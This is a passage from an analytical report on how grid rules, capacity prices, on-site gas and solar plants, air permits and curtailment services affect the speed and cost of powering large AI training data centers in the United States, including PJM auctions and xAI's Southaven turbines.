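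New England's operator and its transmission owners propose a similar agreement, with an exit fee, credit support and upgrade costs charged directly to the customer. The operator would also require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply. That requirement could delay even a very rich developer, because gas turbines have long waiting lists. A developer that doesn't want to wait would have to accept service that the operator can cut.

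### Why a higher price hardly slows a frontier developer

A 1 GW site that runs at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour the electricity costs about $526 million, so a 50% price rise would add about $263 million. Renting a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $10–13 billion a year on Patel's figures from early 2026, and most of that pays for chips and the servers around them. Even at the low end of that range, the charges look small:

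| Charge | Cost a year | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% rise in the price of electricity | $263 million | 2.6% |
| PJM capacity charge for 1 GW at the July 2026 price | $119 million | 1.2% |
| Minimum charges on 100 MW of unused capacity in the Ohio example | $10 million | 0.1% |
| SPP upgrade bill of $275 million, spread over 40 years | $7 million | 0.1% |

Waiting costs far more, because a developer that pays $10 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing capacity it can't switch on loses $263 million in less than ten days. The price of electricity would have to rise from $60 to about $345 per megawatt-hour to increase the cost of that capacity by a quarter. A utility commission would struggle to defend that rate as just and reasonable, because it would far exceed the cost of service.

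Price can still influence where a developer builds. A developer choosing between two sites that would open on the same date has good reason to pick the cheaper one.

The calculation is very different for a speculator. For a landowner with a one-in-ten chance of selling a site to a cloud company at a profit of $100 million, the expected profit is $10 million, so paying $100,000 for a study is a good bet. Signing a contract with $277 million of collateral is a terrible bet, because nine times out of ten the landowner would owe minimum charges for a campus that nobody built.

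Collateral and minimum charges remove weak requests but do little to stop strong ones. They may speed up the strong requests, because utilities redo fewer studies and can order equipment earlier. Smaller AI and cloud companies may lose out, since they could have real customers but no strong credit rating, and money they post as collateral isn't available for chips.

### Who pays in PJM

Even when a tariff makes a developer pay for its own substation, the developer's demand can still raise the price everyone else pays for capacity. In PJM's auctions all capacity normally earns the same price, and the July 2026 auction bought 138,318 MW. At that volume, each $100 increase in the price per megawatt per day adds about $5 billion to the annual cost, and existing customers owe most of it because they make up most of the demand.

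The price rose from $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 to the $325 cap for the year that begins in June 2028. The Energy News Beat reports in *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* that the total rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion a year over the same period. PJM estimates that the latest price would have been about $555 without the cap.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers. Their share of the July auction was $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Carrier Management (2026) reports the same result as an increase of more than 60% over what the auction would have cost without data centers.

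These figures are estimates of what would have happened in a market without data centers. The comparison is uncertain, because owners might have closed more old power plants if they had expected less demand. The monitor is also promoting its own remedy, a separate auction for data centers. Not all of the $16.4 billion will reach customers' bills. Phillips reports PJM's explanation in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, which is that the total is supply times price, while some customers have arrangements that shield them from the auction price.

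Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to data centers that had not been built. A speculative project can therefore raise household bills if it gets into PJM's demand forecast, even if the developer later gives up. This is a stronger reason to require collateral than the time engineers waste on such projects.

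Data centers account for less of the total cost of wholesale power. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, reports that PJM's wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026, and that data centers made up 9% of the total. Small increases in demand have affected the price of capacity more than any other part of the bill.

The next auction is scheduled for December 9–15, 2026. On November 27, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone it until PJM removes data centers from the forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. The monitor also wants a delay and warns that the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). PJM's board refused, saying that the price cap protects consumers and that buying less capacity would worsen an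 existing shortage.

Taking unbuilt data centers out of the forecast would lower the price, but if they opened anyway, PJM would have bought too little capacity to serve them. The monitor's separate auction deals with this by requiring data centers either to contract for their own generation or to buy capacity under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then not have to pay for projects that fail or cover the higher price of supplying those that succeed.

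PJM's original plan for its special purchase of new capacity would have spread the cost over all customers in each zone. FERC suspended that plan largely for this reason, and the Department of Energy argued that large loads should pay instead of households. PJM's revised plan of October 29 divides the cost according to how much large-load demand grows between summer 2026 and 2028–29.

### When a large load lowers other people's bills

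Other customers' electricity rates tend to fall if a new customer pays more than it costs to serve and tend to rise if it pays less, according to *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates* by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG). ESIG then worked with the consulting firm Brattle to estimate how large the effect could be. They modeled a single 500 MW load joining a 3 GW utility area, under dozens of scenarios in four types of power market. Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, an interview with two of the researchers, reports that other customers' rates fell by as much as 6% or rose by as much as 9%.

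One campus can do either, as a simple example shows. Suppose a utility collects $1 billion a year from its existing customers and a new campus will pay it $150 million.

- If the grid has spare capacity and serving the campus costs $90 million, the utility has $60 million left over and can cut other bills by 6%.
- If the utility needs new plants and lines that cost $240 million a year, it is $90 million short and has to raise other bills by 9%.
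- If the grid has spare capacity but the campus uses half the power it reserved, it may pay only $75 million against the same $90 million of costs, so other bills rise by 1.5%. An 85% minimum on the whole payment would bring in $127.5 million and turn that increase into a cut of almost 4%.

The host of the interview concludes that regulators control most of the deciding factors. They do control minimum charges, but they can't quickly create spare capacity, and they lose some control when a regional market spreads costs over several states.

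The consulting firm E3 reviewed 11 studies for *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) and found no evidence of systematic cost shifting in the research available so far, although it warns that some risk remains. E3 discloses that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the work. Its conclusion is compatible with the PJM monitor's, because capacity prices can rise sharply in one region that has run short of power plants even if data centers have no consistent effect on retail rates across the country.

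### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for the new generation their data centers need, cover the full cost of grid upgrades and make minimum payments whether or not they use the power. They also promised to invest locally and, where feasible, to make their backup generators available in grid emergencies. The Pledge isn't legally binding and has no penalties, but the accompanying proclamation describes the promises as national policy, so consumer advocates can cite it in rate cases.

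The companies that made these promises can afford most of them, but paying for new generation is hard because of the wait for new plants. Joseph Bowring, the head of PJM's monitor, also says companies can't keep the Pledge in PJM under the current rules. They buy from the same auction as other customers, so their demand raises those customers' prices even if the companies pay their own bills in full.

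The Wisconsin dispute shows how companies may interpret the Pledge in practice. Microsoft told FERC that it was fully committed to paying for its infrastructure, but objected to the charges in the same filing. Without an agreed definition of the full cost, a company can promise to pay it and still dispute what it owes.

### How bills turn into opposition

New Jersey's utility regulator said PJM's capacity prices were the main reason household bills rose by about $23 to $28 a month in June 2025. Such increases are hard to trace to one cause. In Pennsylvania, the average residential bill rose from about $106 in 2020 to $167 in 2025, for reasons that include fuel, storm damage, old equipment and data centers. Households near a new data center may reasonably connect it to their higher bills, even where it contributed little.

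Maryland's consumer advocate complains that PJM's rules assign the state $2 billion in capital costs for transmission projects that data centers made necessary, although "hardly any" of those data centers are in Maryland. The state's residents help pay for the projects without getting the local tax revenue or jobs.

In Ohio, activists gathered 2,500 signatures against AEP Ohio's latest rate request. The state utilities commission allowed the company an extra $11 million in base distribution revenue, instead of the $97 million it first asked for, and approved a minimum monthly charge for new data centers (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026). Five data center companies have offered $8.4 million in bill assistance, which Shillcock calculates would help only about 21,000 people in a territory with 1.5 million customers (*Few Ohioans facing higher electric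 bills will benefit*, 2026). The companies could easily afford to help more. At the rent Patel gives, opposition that delays one gigawatt by a day costs a developer about $27 million, more than three times their combined offer.

Under an order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August 2026, Pennsylvania gives data centers above 25 MW quicker state reviews if they commit to new power supplies from the same part of PJM's grid and agree to pay all the costs they cause. The state won't consider applications from other developers until they have all their local permits. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania expects this to weed out speculators because "they're not going to want to spend five years in the permitting process."

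## Whether on-site power plants can bypass the queue

Developers that want power from the grid face connection studies, minimum charges and collateral requirements. A developer that builds its own power plant "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter, can avoid some of these and may get power years sooner. If frontier developers can get enough of these plants, neither slow grid connections nor rules that slow them further will delay training runs much.

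### Four ways to use the grid

Holbrook and colleagues sort sites by what their connection to the grid allows:

| Arrangement | Main source of power | What the grid connection allows |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid, with on-site generators only as backup | Drawing all the power the site needs |
| Grid-parallel | Both the grid and an on-site plant | Drawing power up to a limit, and sometimes selling it |
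| Export-only | An on-site plant | Selling surplus power but not drawing any |
| Off-grid | An on-site plant | There is no connection |

A grid-parallel site can have a grid connection smaller than its full demand. For example, a 1,000 MW data center with a 1,200 MW plant might have permission to draw only 250 MW from the grid. The utility then has to reserve 250 MW for the site instead of 1,000 MW, but if the whole plant fails, the data center has to get 750 MW from another source or cut its demand by that amount. An export-only plant is still synchronized with the grid, so the grid operator has to study it. Of these arrangements, only an off-grid site needs no grid connection.

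Many on-site plants are bridges, which supply a site until its grid connection arrives. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, propose three phases:

1. Within about 24 months, the developer installs small gas turbines or engines along with batteries, and opens the first buildings.
2. By about month 36, it adds the large transformer and high-voltage breaker that the grid connection will need.
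3. After 48 to 60 months, the connection arrives. The developer keeps some generators as backup and removes the rest.

This order follows the equipment's lead times, which are 9 to 15 months for batteries, 18 to 24 for small turbines, and 36 to 52 for main transformers. Ghosh and colleagues tested the design's electrical stability only in simulations, but xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, also started on turbines and later moved to the grid.

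A developer that uses on-site generators until its grid connection is ready can start training without waiting for the utility. If the connection is late, the developer runs the generators for longer. Some developers don't plan to connect at all. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to join PJM's grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

| Source | When it can run | Spare capacity | Air permit |
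|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines, about 400 MW each | Four years or more | High, because one failure removes hundreds of megawatts | Usually a full federal review |
| Small gas turbines, about 30–60 MW | 18–24 months for delivery | A few extra units | Full review unless the plant is small or limits its hours |
| Reciprocating engines, 0.5–20 MW | Sooner than large turbines | Many small units, so one failure hardly matters | Full review unless the plant is small or limits its hours |
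| Fuel cells | Sooner than large turbines | Many small units | Often a simpler state permit |
| Solar with batteries | About 24 months | Extra panels and batteries for long cloudy spells | None, as nothing burns |

Reciprocating engines work like truck or ship engines. Utilities buy few of them, so data centers face less competition for them than for large turbines, whose makers have no free delivery slots before 2030. Engine makers are also expanding faster. INNIO, for example, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. A buyer that wants a turbine sooner can take over someone else's order, and in one public case the buyer paid 46% more in total than the original price.

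On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a 10–20 MW gas plant in eastern Colorado produces electricity at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that a 320 MW plant produces it for about 15 cents less. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. Solar with batteries costs 21 cents at one site in western Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California, although the two get about the same sunshine over a year. The foggy site costs more because its batteries have to last through a much worse cloudy spell.

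How much spare capacity a site needs depends mostly on the size of its generating units. A 400 MW site that has to survive the failure of its largest unit needs a second 400 MW turbine if it runs on one, but only one extra unit if it runs on 40 MW turbines or 4 MW engines. In practice, a site that runs on engines needs more than one spare, because several engines will be out for maintenance at once. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2,125 MW, for 1,400 MW of computing equipment. If cooling and losses add 20%, the site has about a quarter more capacity than it needs.

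Developers can save money on spare generating capacity by accepting more interruptions. The American grid is available about 99.93% of the time, which means roughly six hours of outages a year. Meta aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, which allows 88 hours. Training can tolerate outages better than a bank's website can, though expensive chips sit idle during each one.

The sudden swings in a training cluster's demand are harder to handle off the grid. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which put extra wear on the turbines' shafts and led xAI to install 150 MW of batteries. Ghosh and colleagues write that a small turbine can change its output by only 10–15% a minute, whereas a battery responds in about a tenth of a second. Swings can also increase pollution, because modern turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their rated output. Fuel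 cells also need storage to handle the swings. At the ratio Holbrook and colleagues give, the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it almost instantly. The largest existing installation they cite has 58 MW.

### 75 GW ordered, 3 GW running

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site. About 20 GW of that came in the second quarter of 2026. Yet they expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of the year.

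The two figures measure different things. At Shackelford, each gigawatt of computing equipment needs about 1.5 GW of engines, and at that ratio 75 GW of generators would power about 50 GW of computing. Around 6% of that 50 GW will be running by the end of the year. Much of the gap is due to timing, since a turbine ordered this spring can't be running yet. But some buyers have ordered turbines without a site to put them on, and some projects have failed after ordering, though their turbines often go to another buyer.

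SemiAnalysis has promoted on-site gas since 2025, and a large order book supports its forecast. Outsiders can't check the order total, just as they can't check the firm's revenue figures. The projects named in the article add up to 15–20 GW, at most about a quarter of the orders.

Public permits provide an independent count of on-site power plants, but the total would include many that nobody will build. One Texas campus has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW. Another Texas developer got a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells in 26 days for a $900 fee. A better count would include only projects with a gas contract and generators visible on the site.

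### Putting a price on waiting

Newkirk and colleagues ask which source of power is cheapest once a developer counts the computing it loses while it waits. They model 100,000 H100 chips that train almost continuously, the example used earlier for a site with a design load of 131 MW. For each of 4,317 locations in the continental United States, they compare four options:

- solar panels and batteries linked by alternating current (AC), the kind the grid uses
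- solar panels and batteries linked by direct current (DC), the kind that panels, batteries and chips use
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- a grid connection at the local industrial price

The DC design needs less conversion equipment and wastes less power, which makes it 18% cheaper than the AC design on average. For each off-grid option, a program looks for the cheapest design that can meet the full load in at least 99% of hours. The authors then add the value of the chips' lost time to the cost of the electricity:

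speed-adjusted cost = (cost of building and running the power supply + value of computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

Each of these amounts is added up over 27 years, with later years discounted by 7% a year. An hour of one chip's time is worth $2.40, the rental price of an H100. A year's wait for 100,000 chips therefore costs 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion. Spread over the electricity the site will use, that comes to roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

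The model assumes that solar takes two years to build, gas takes four, and the grid takes two and a half to five, depending on the region. If waiting cost nothing, the grid would usually be cheapest. Once waiting has a price, the ranking changes:

| Cheapest option | Share of locations if gas takes 4 years | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 85% | 55% |
| Gas | Almost none | 35% |
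| Grid | 15% | 9% |

Most of the regional differences can be explained by comparing the extra cost of on-site power with the value of starting sooner. In West Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 21 cents more than the cheapest grid power. Starting one year earlier is worth almost enough to cover that difference, and starting three years earlier is worth far more. Grid power is still the better option in East Texas and Georgia, where the modeled electricity price is very low and the wait is only three years.

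### The assumptions behind the solar result

The model assumes every chip sits idle for the whole wait. That makes sense for a developer that already has its chips, and a frontier developer may value them at more than the rental price. But a developer that can delay buying chips loses only the profit it would have earned from them. If an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to run, as Patel estimates, renting it out at $2.40 leaves a profit of $1.00. Newkirk and colleagues find that solar and the grid break even at a median value of $1.61 an hour. At $1.00, the grid would be better than solar in more than half the locations.

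The result also depends heavily on how long gas plants take to build. In the model, turbines take three years to arrive, and 30% of construction has to wait for them. Ghosh and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for small turbines. The model also leaves out engines and fuel cells, which developers are now buying in large numbers. Cutting the gas timeline from four years to three makes gas the preferred option in a third of the country. Cutting it to two would remove solar's speed advantage, and gas is cheaper than solar for large sites in most places. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should build today.

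The two-year timeline for solar may be too short for the largest sites. It assumes that land is easy to get and doesn't account for differences in permitting times between places. At the paper's figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt, a site that uses 1 GW on average would need at least 26 square miles of panels, more than the area of Manhattan, even if the panels averaged a quarter of their rated output. Extra panels for winter and cloudy weather would take more land.

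No one has yet shown that the DC design works at this scale, and some of its safety equipment isn't commercially available. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a much smaller solar site in Nevada, with 12 MW of panels, used car batteries and grid backup. Crusoe says the site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

The comparison with the grid leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. It also uses waiting times from the queue for power plants, which may be longer or shorter than those for data centers. The more general finding, that a long wait costs far more than expensive electricity, also follows from Patel's rental prices, at least for developers that already have their chips.

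### Permits and pipelines

A developer that burns gas for power usually needs an air permit, even if the plant is off the grid. Regulators start from the plant's potential to emit, which is the pollution it would release if it ran at full power all year. A gas turbine or engine plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant normally needs a full federal review, which the state usually carries out. The review requires the best available pollution controls, modeling of the plant's effect on the air, and public comment. The Clean Air Act gives the regulator a year to decide once the application is complete.

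By Holbrook and colleagues' figures, even engines with good emission controls reach the threshold of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times that amount. The threshold is much lower where the air is already polluted. For the pollutants that form smog, it is 50 tons in Chicago and 25 in Dallas and Houston, and a developer whose plant exceeds it has to pay for emission cuts elsewhere in the area.

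Some developers accept limits on running hours to stay below the 250-ton threshold. Project Jupiter's developer split its plant in two and asked for a cap of 248.9 tons on one half. New Mexico's environment department said it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, however, it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The state's Supreme Court nevertheless paused the new permit case in August 2026 and refused to lift the pause in September.

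Gas also has to reach the site. In Texas, a developer can often build its own pipeline with approval from one state commission, although it can't force landowners to let a purely private line cross their land. Interstate pipelines need FERC's approval. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for new power plants that will serve a Meta campus through the grid should take 19 months from federal filing to first gas. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in service on August 15, 2026, but it had no approved route on that date.

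### Sharing a plant with the grid

Texas treats new and existing power plants differently. State law generally requires the utility commission to review any deal in which a data center would take power directly from a plant that was already serving the grid in September 2025. The concern is that the data center would use power that other customers rely on. In May 2026 the commission approved such a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. When ERCOT orders it, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes so that the plant can send its full output to the grid.

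A new plant doesn't need this review. Under ERCOT's new rules, a 1,000 MW site that builds its own plant could connect if it agrees never to draw more than, say, 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT says the site doesn't get a faster connection, but it can run more of its equipment before the grid upgrades are finished.

PJM's proposal would limit netting, the practice of subtracting a site's own generation from its demand when calculating its grid use. Netting can let a site avoid charges for a grid it relies on as backup, a concern other utilities raised about Amazon's deal with Talen. PJM would let a retail customer net at most 50 MW, with exemptions for some existing contracts and for plants that also supply useful heat, according to Holland & Knight. A 500 MW cluster with a 500 MW plant would then count as 450 MW of grid demand even when it drew no power from the grid. The site could ask for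 a service that lets PJM cut its supply, or go fully off the grid and avoid the cap.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, has gone further than any other frontier developer in running power plants before settling their permits. At Colossus 1 in Memphis it ran up to 35 turbines that the civil rights group NAACP said had no permits. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

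For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator treated trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The NAACP says xAI installed its first turbines between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 on site, totaling 495 MW, by April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives a count of 57 by June. In March, the state's Permit Board had approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

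The NAACP sued in April 2026. It estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the federal threshold. xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt. Federal law counts a turbine as stationary if it isn't "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", as quoted by DeSoto County News. A turbine on a parked trailer seems to be stationary under that definition.

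On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines weren't mobile sources and let the case continue. Earlier that month, she had denied the Justice Department's request to dismiss the suit. The department had called the turbines a matter of national security. As of the October 30 ruling, Brown had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop the turbines while the case continues. On November 30, the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

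xAI has meanwhile been moving to permitted power. In July it agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines then at the site, as Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports. In November the Permit Board upheld the permit for the permanent plant after a two-day hearing, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. Regulators say the company could also owe $6.1 million for alleged violations of its water permits.

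So far these disputes have cost xAI little compared with the value of the power. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). At Patel's rental prices, the computing that 495 MW supports is worth more than $10 million a day, so the maximum daily penalty for a single violation would be about 1% of that. An order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious.

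Other developers may find this route harder to copy. If Brown's reasoning survives an appeal, they won't be able to avoid a permit in Mississippi by putting a turbine on a trailer. A federal rule from January 2026 also confirmed that all but the smallest turbines fall under federal emission standards, though portable engines that stay for less than 12 months may still be exempt. And xAI had the support of Mississippi and the Justice Department, whereas New Mexico's regulators and courts have delayed Project Jupiter.

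### How much can grid rules still delay?

A developer that can choose between the grid and its own plant waits for whichever comes first:

time to power = the smaller of (wait for the grid, wait for an on-site plant)

If the grid takes five years and an on-site plant takes three, a rule that adds two years to grid connections doesn't delay the developer, but a permit dispute that adds a year to the on-site plant delays the developer by the full year. Some of the ability to slow a cluster therefore passes from utilities and FERC to air regulators, pipeline authorities and courts. An air regulator normally has no more authority than a utility commission to consider what an AI model might do. A moratorium on data centers would still apply to off-grid sites, because it restricts the building itself.

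Most new data centers can't bypass the grid yet. On-site plants will power 3 GW by the end of 2026, at most a seventh of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add this year. But the companies that a slowdown would target are the best able to avoid waiting for the grid, since OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have on-site plants running or on order.

The next two years should show whether the orders turn into working plants. Holbrook and colleagues expect the amount of computing powered by on-site plants to at least double each year for several years, which should bring it to at least 6 GW by the end of 2027 and 12 GW by the end of 2028. Doubling again would bring it to only about 24 GW by the end of 2029, roughly half of what the current orders could support.

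To measure how much time developers save, someone would need to record more than total capacity. For each plant, they would need the dates when the developer ordered equipment, got its air permit and gas contract, and first produced power, as well as the date the local utility had offered for a grid connection. They would also need to know how much power the plant delivered in its first year. If most plants start two or more years before the utility's date and run reliably, rules that only slow grid connections will do little to slow frontier developers. Those rules can still cause long delays if permits, pipelines or breakdowns use up most of the time saved.

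## Can training be interrupted or split to fit the existing grid?

A developer that doesn't want to wait for grid upgrades or its own power plant can try to use the grid's existing capacity. It can agree to cut its demand when the grid is under strain, or split one training run among several sites that each need a smaller connection.

### Room outside the peak hours

Much of the grid's capacity is unused outside peak hours. Average demand is about 59% of the peak in PJM and 51% in New England, according to figures from Bashir and colleagues. Connection studies usually don't account for this. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Grid to Chip* that grid operators compare a customer's maximum demand with the capacity left at the annual peak, and give no credit for a willingness to reduce demand.

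Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW, and existing demand on it reaches 950 MW on a few August afternoons but otherwise stays below 600 MW. An operator who wants guaranteed full power year-round for a 400 MW cluster has to wait for a bigger line. If the operator agrees to cut the cluster's draw to 50 MW on those afternoons, the cluster can connect now.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load could connect across the United States on such terms. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each region, they treated the highest recorded demand as the most the system could serve, then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand within that limit. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a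 chosen share of the electricity it could use in a year.

| Share of the new load's electricity cut | New load that fits | Equivalent time at zero power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours a year |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 hours a year |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours a year |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 hours a year |

Even the lowest figure exceeds the 65 GW of data centers that Cleanview counts in operation nationwide. The cuts are also usually partial. At the 0.5% rate, they occur in about 177 hours a year, so the average cut is about a quarter of the new load.

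These figures are better read as an upper limit than a forecast. The study doesn't model transmission lines, so a region can have spare capacity in the study while the line to a particular campus is full. It also assumes that the plants that met the record peak can run whenever needed, although owners shut many of them for repairs in spring and autumn. PJM is already buying less capacity than its reliability target requires, so its record peak isn't a safe limit for load.

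Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, do include the lines. They simulated three data centers on a standard test network for every hour of a year and looked for the largest total capacity the network could host:

| Flexibility | Capacity the network can host |
|---|---|
| None | 4,635 MW |
| Moving users' requests between sites | 5.4% more |
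| Postponing work that can wait | 21.3% more |
| Both | 34.4% more, or 6,232 MW |

Postponing work helps about four times as much as moving it, which is encouraging for training because no user is waiting for an answer. But the postponed work has to fit into later hours, so the servers need spare capacity then. On a frontier cluster that already runs at nearly full capacity, postponing work would make the training run take longer. The percentages also come from one test network and may be quite different on a real one.

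A developer can instead ask for a smaller firm connection and cover the difference itself. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) calculates how far solar panels, batteries and postponed work can shrink the connection on a fixed budget. With $100 million, the reduction is about 6% for a site with nearly constant demand, which training resembles, and 13.3% for one whose demand follows the time of day. Postponing work mostly saves money on batteries. With a $10 million budget, letting 5% of the load wait for up to an hour cuts the battery from 15.3 to 4.9 MWh and shrinks the connection slightly more than if no work could wait.

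### What the cuts cost a training run

A training run might need 100 days, or 2,400 hours, at full power. If the grid operator cuts 0.5% of the run's electricity and computing falls in proportion, the run takes 2,400 ÷ 0.995 hours and finishes about 12 hours late. The delay could be longer if a year's cuts all fell within the run.

| | 0.5% curtailment | 5% curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if cuts are spread evenly over the year | 12 hours | 5.3 days |
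| Delay if the whole year's cuts fall during the run | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| Rent for idle capacity on a 1 GW site, at $10 billion a year | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |

Stopping and restarting adds to these losses. Developers save a run's progress at intervals, and an interruption without warning erases the work done since the last save. In the Duke study, cuts at the 0.5% rate last about two hours on average, which implies more than 80 cuts a year, or about 23 during a 100-day run. If each restart wasted half an hour, the 12-hour delay would nearly double. Developers can avoid most restarts by slowing the chips during partial cuts instead of stopping them.

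Even at the 5% rate, a cluster that opens three years early loses about 55 days' worth of computing over those three years, so it still gains nearly three years' worth compared with waiting.

### The services on offer

Grid operators have started to turn this trade into formal services. PJM's three new options come from FERC's December 2025 order on co-located loads. FERC later clarified that customers with their own power plants could also use these options, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

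| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| PJM interim service | Power before the grid upgrades are finished, subject to cuts |
| PJM firm contract demand | Guaranteed power up to an agreed limit |
| PJM non-firm contract demand | Power up to an agreed limit, subject to cuts |
| SPP conditional service | Non-firm power for up to seven years, as a bridge to firm service |
| SPP price-adaptive service | Non-firm power for one to ten years, only where the grid needs no upgrades |

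Holland & Knight reports that PJM would require customers on these services to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a customer's first failure to follow an order and end it after the second.

A training cluster can save its progress and stop within five minutes if the developer has prepared for it. But a mistake would lead to a suspension longer than many frontier training runs, and a developer with a gigawatt on this service would pay about $3.3 billion in rent for idle chips. Developers that use the service will therefore want batteries or backup generators even if their software works well.

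SPP's price-adaptive service is much less suitable for training. SPP would cut the customer to zero whenever the local price of electricity exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour, well below the triggers that MISO and the operators in New York and New England propose. If the price were above $25 in 30% of hours, a 100-day run would take 143 days. The developer would idle computing that rents for over $1,100 per megawatt-hour to avoid paying $26 per megawatt-hour for electricity. SPP's seven-year bridge is more attractive because a developer can use it while the utility builds the upgrades.

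All of these services are voluntary. The compulsory cuts that FERC rejected in October would have applied from June 2027, and PJM planned to compensate customers whose power it cut, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement*. A developer can still request firm service in PJM but has to wait for the upgrades.

### Swings too fast for a curtailment order

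A training cluster's power demand can change in far less than five minutes. It can jump within a second because the chips work in lockstep, and even during a run it dips whenever they pause together to exchange results.

The grid has to match generation to demand continuously. Its automatic controls adjust power plants over minutes, and Bashir and colleagues warn that training demand can change too quickly for these controls to follow. The chips in a training cluster also reach their maximum demand together, so the cluster lacks the load diversity that lowers peak demand from homes. If every home on a local line used its maximum at once, demand would be 1.4 to 3 times the actual peak.

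Other grid operators besides SPP also limit how fast a large load may change. The operator in Alberta, Canada, allows 10 MW a minute and Denmark's allows up to 60, according to Song and colleagues. A job that needs 300 MW would take half an hour to reach full power in Alberta and five minutes in Denmark. Besides installing batteries, a developer can smooth its demand with software that runs useless calculations on the chips while they wait, though this wastes electricity.

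### 3,800 MW in about a minute

Data centers can also cause trouble by leaving the grid together. On July 22, 2026, at 7:56 in the morning, a wire on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled loose. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents PJM's account of what followed along with preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility:

1. Protective equipment disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second, as it should. Circuit breakers then tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief fault.
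2. Within half a minute of the line first opening, data centers using 2,970 MW had switched to backup power.
3. With so much less demand on the grid, the voltage rose. About a minute later, that drove another 1,099 MW to backup power.
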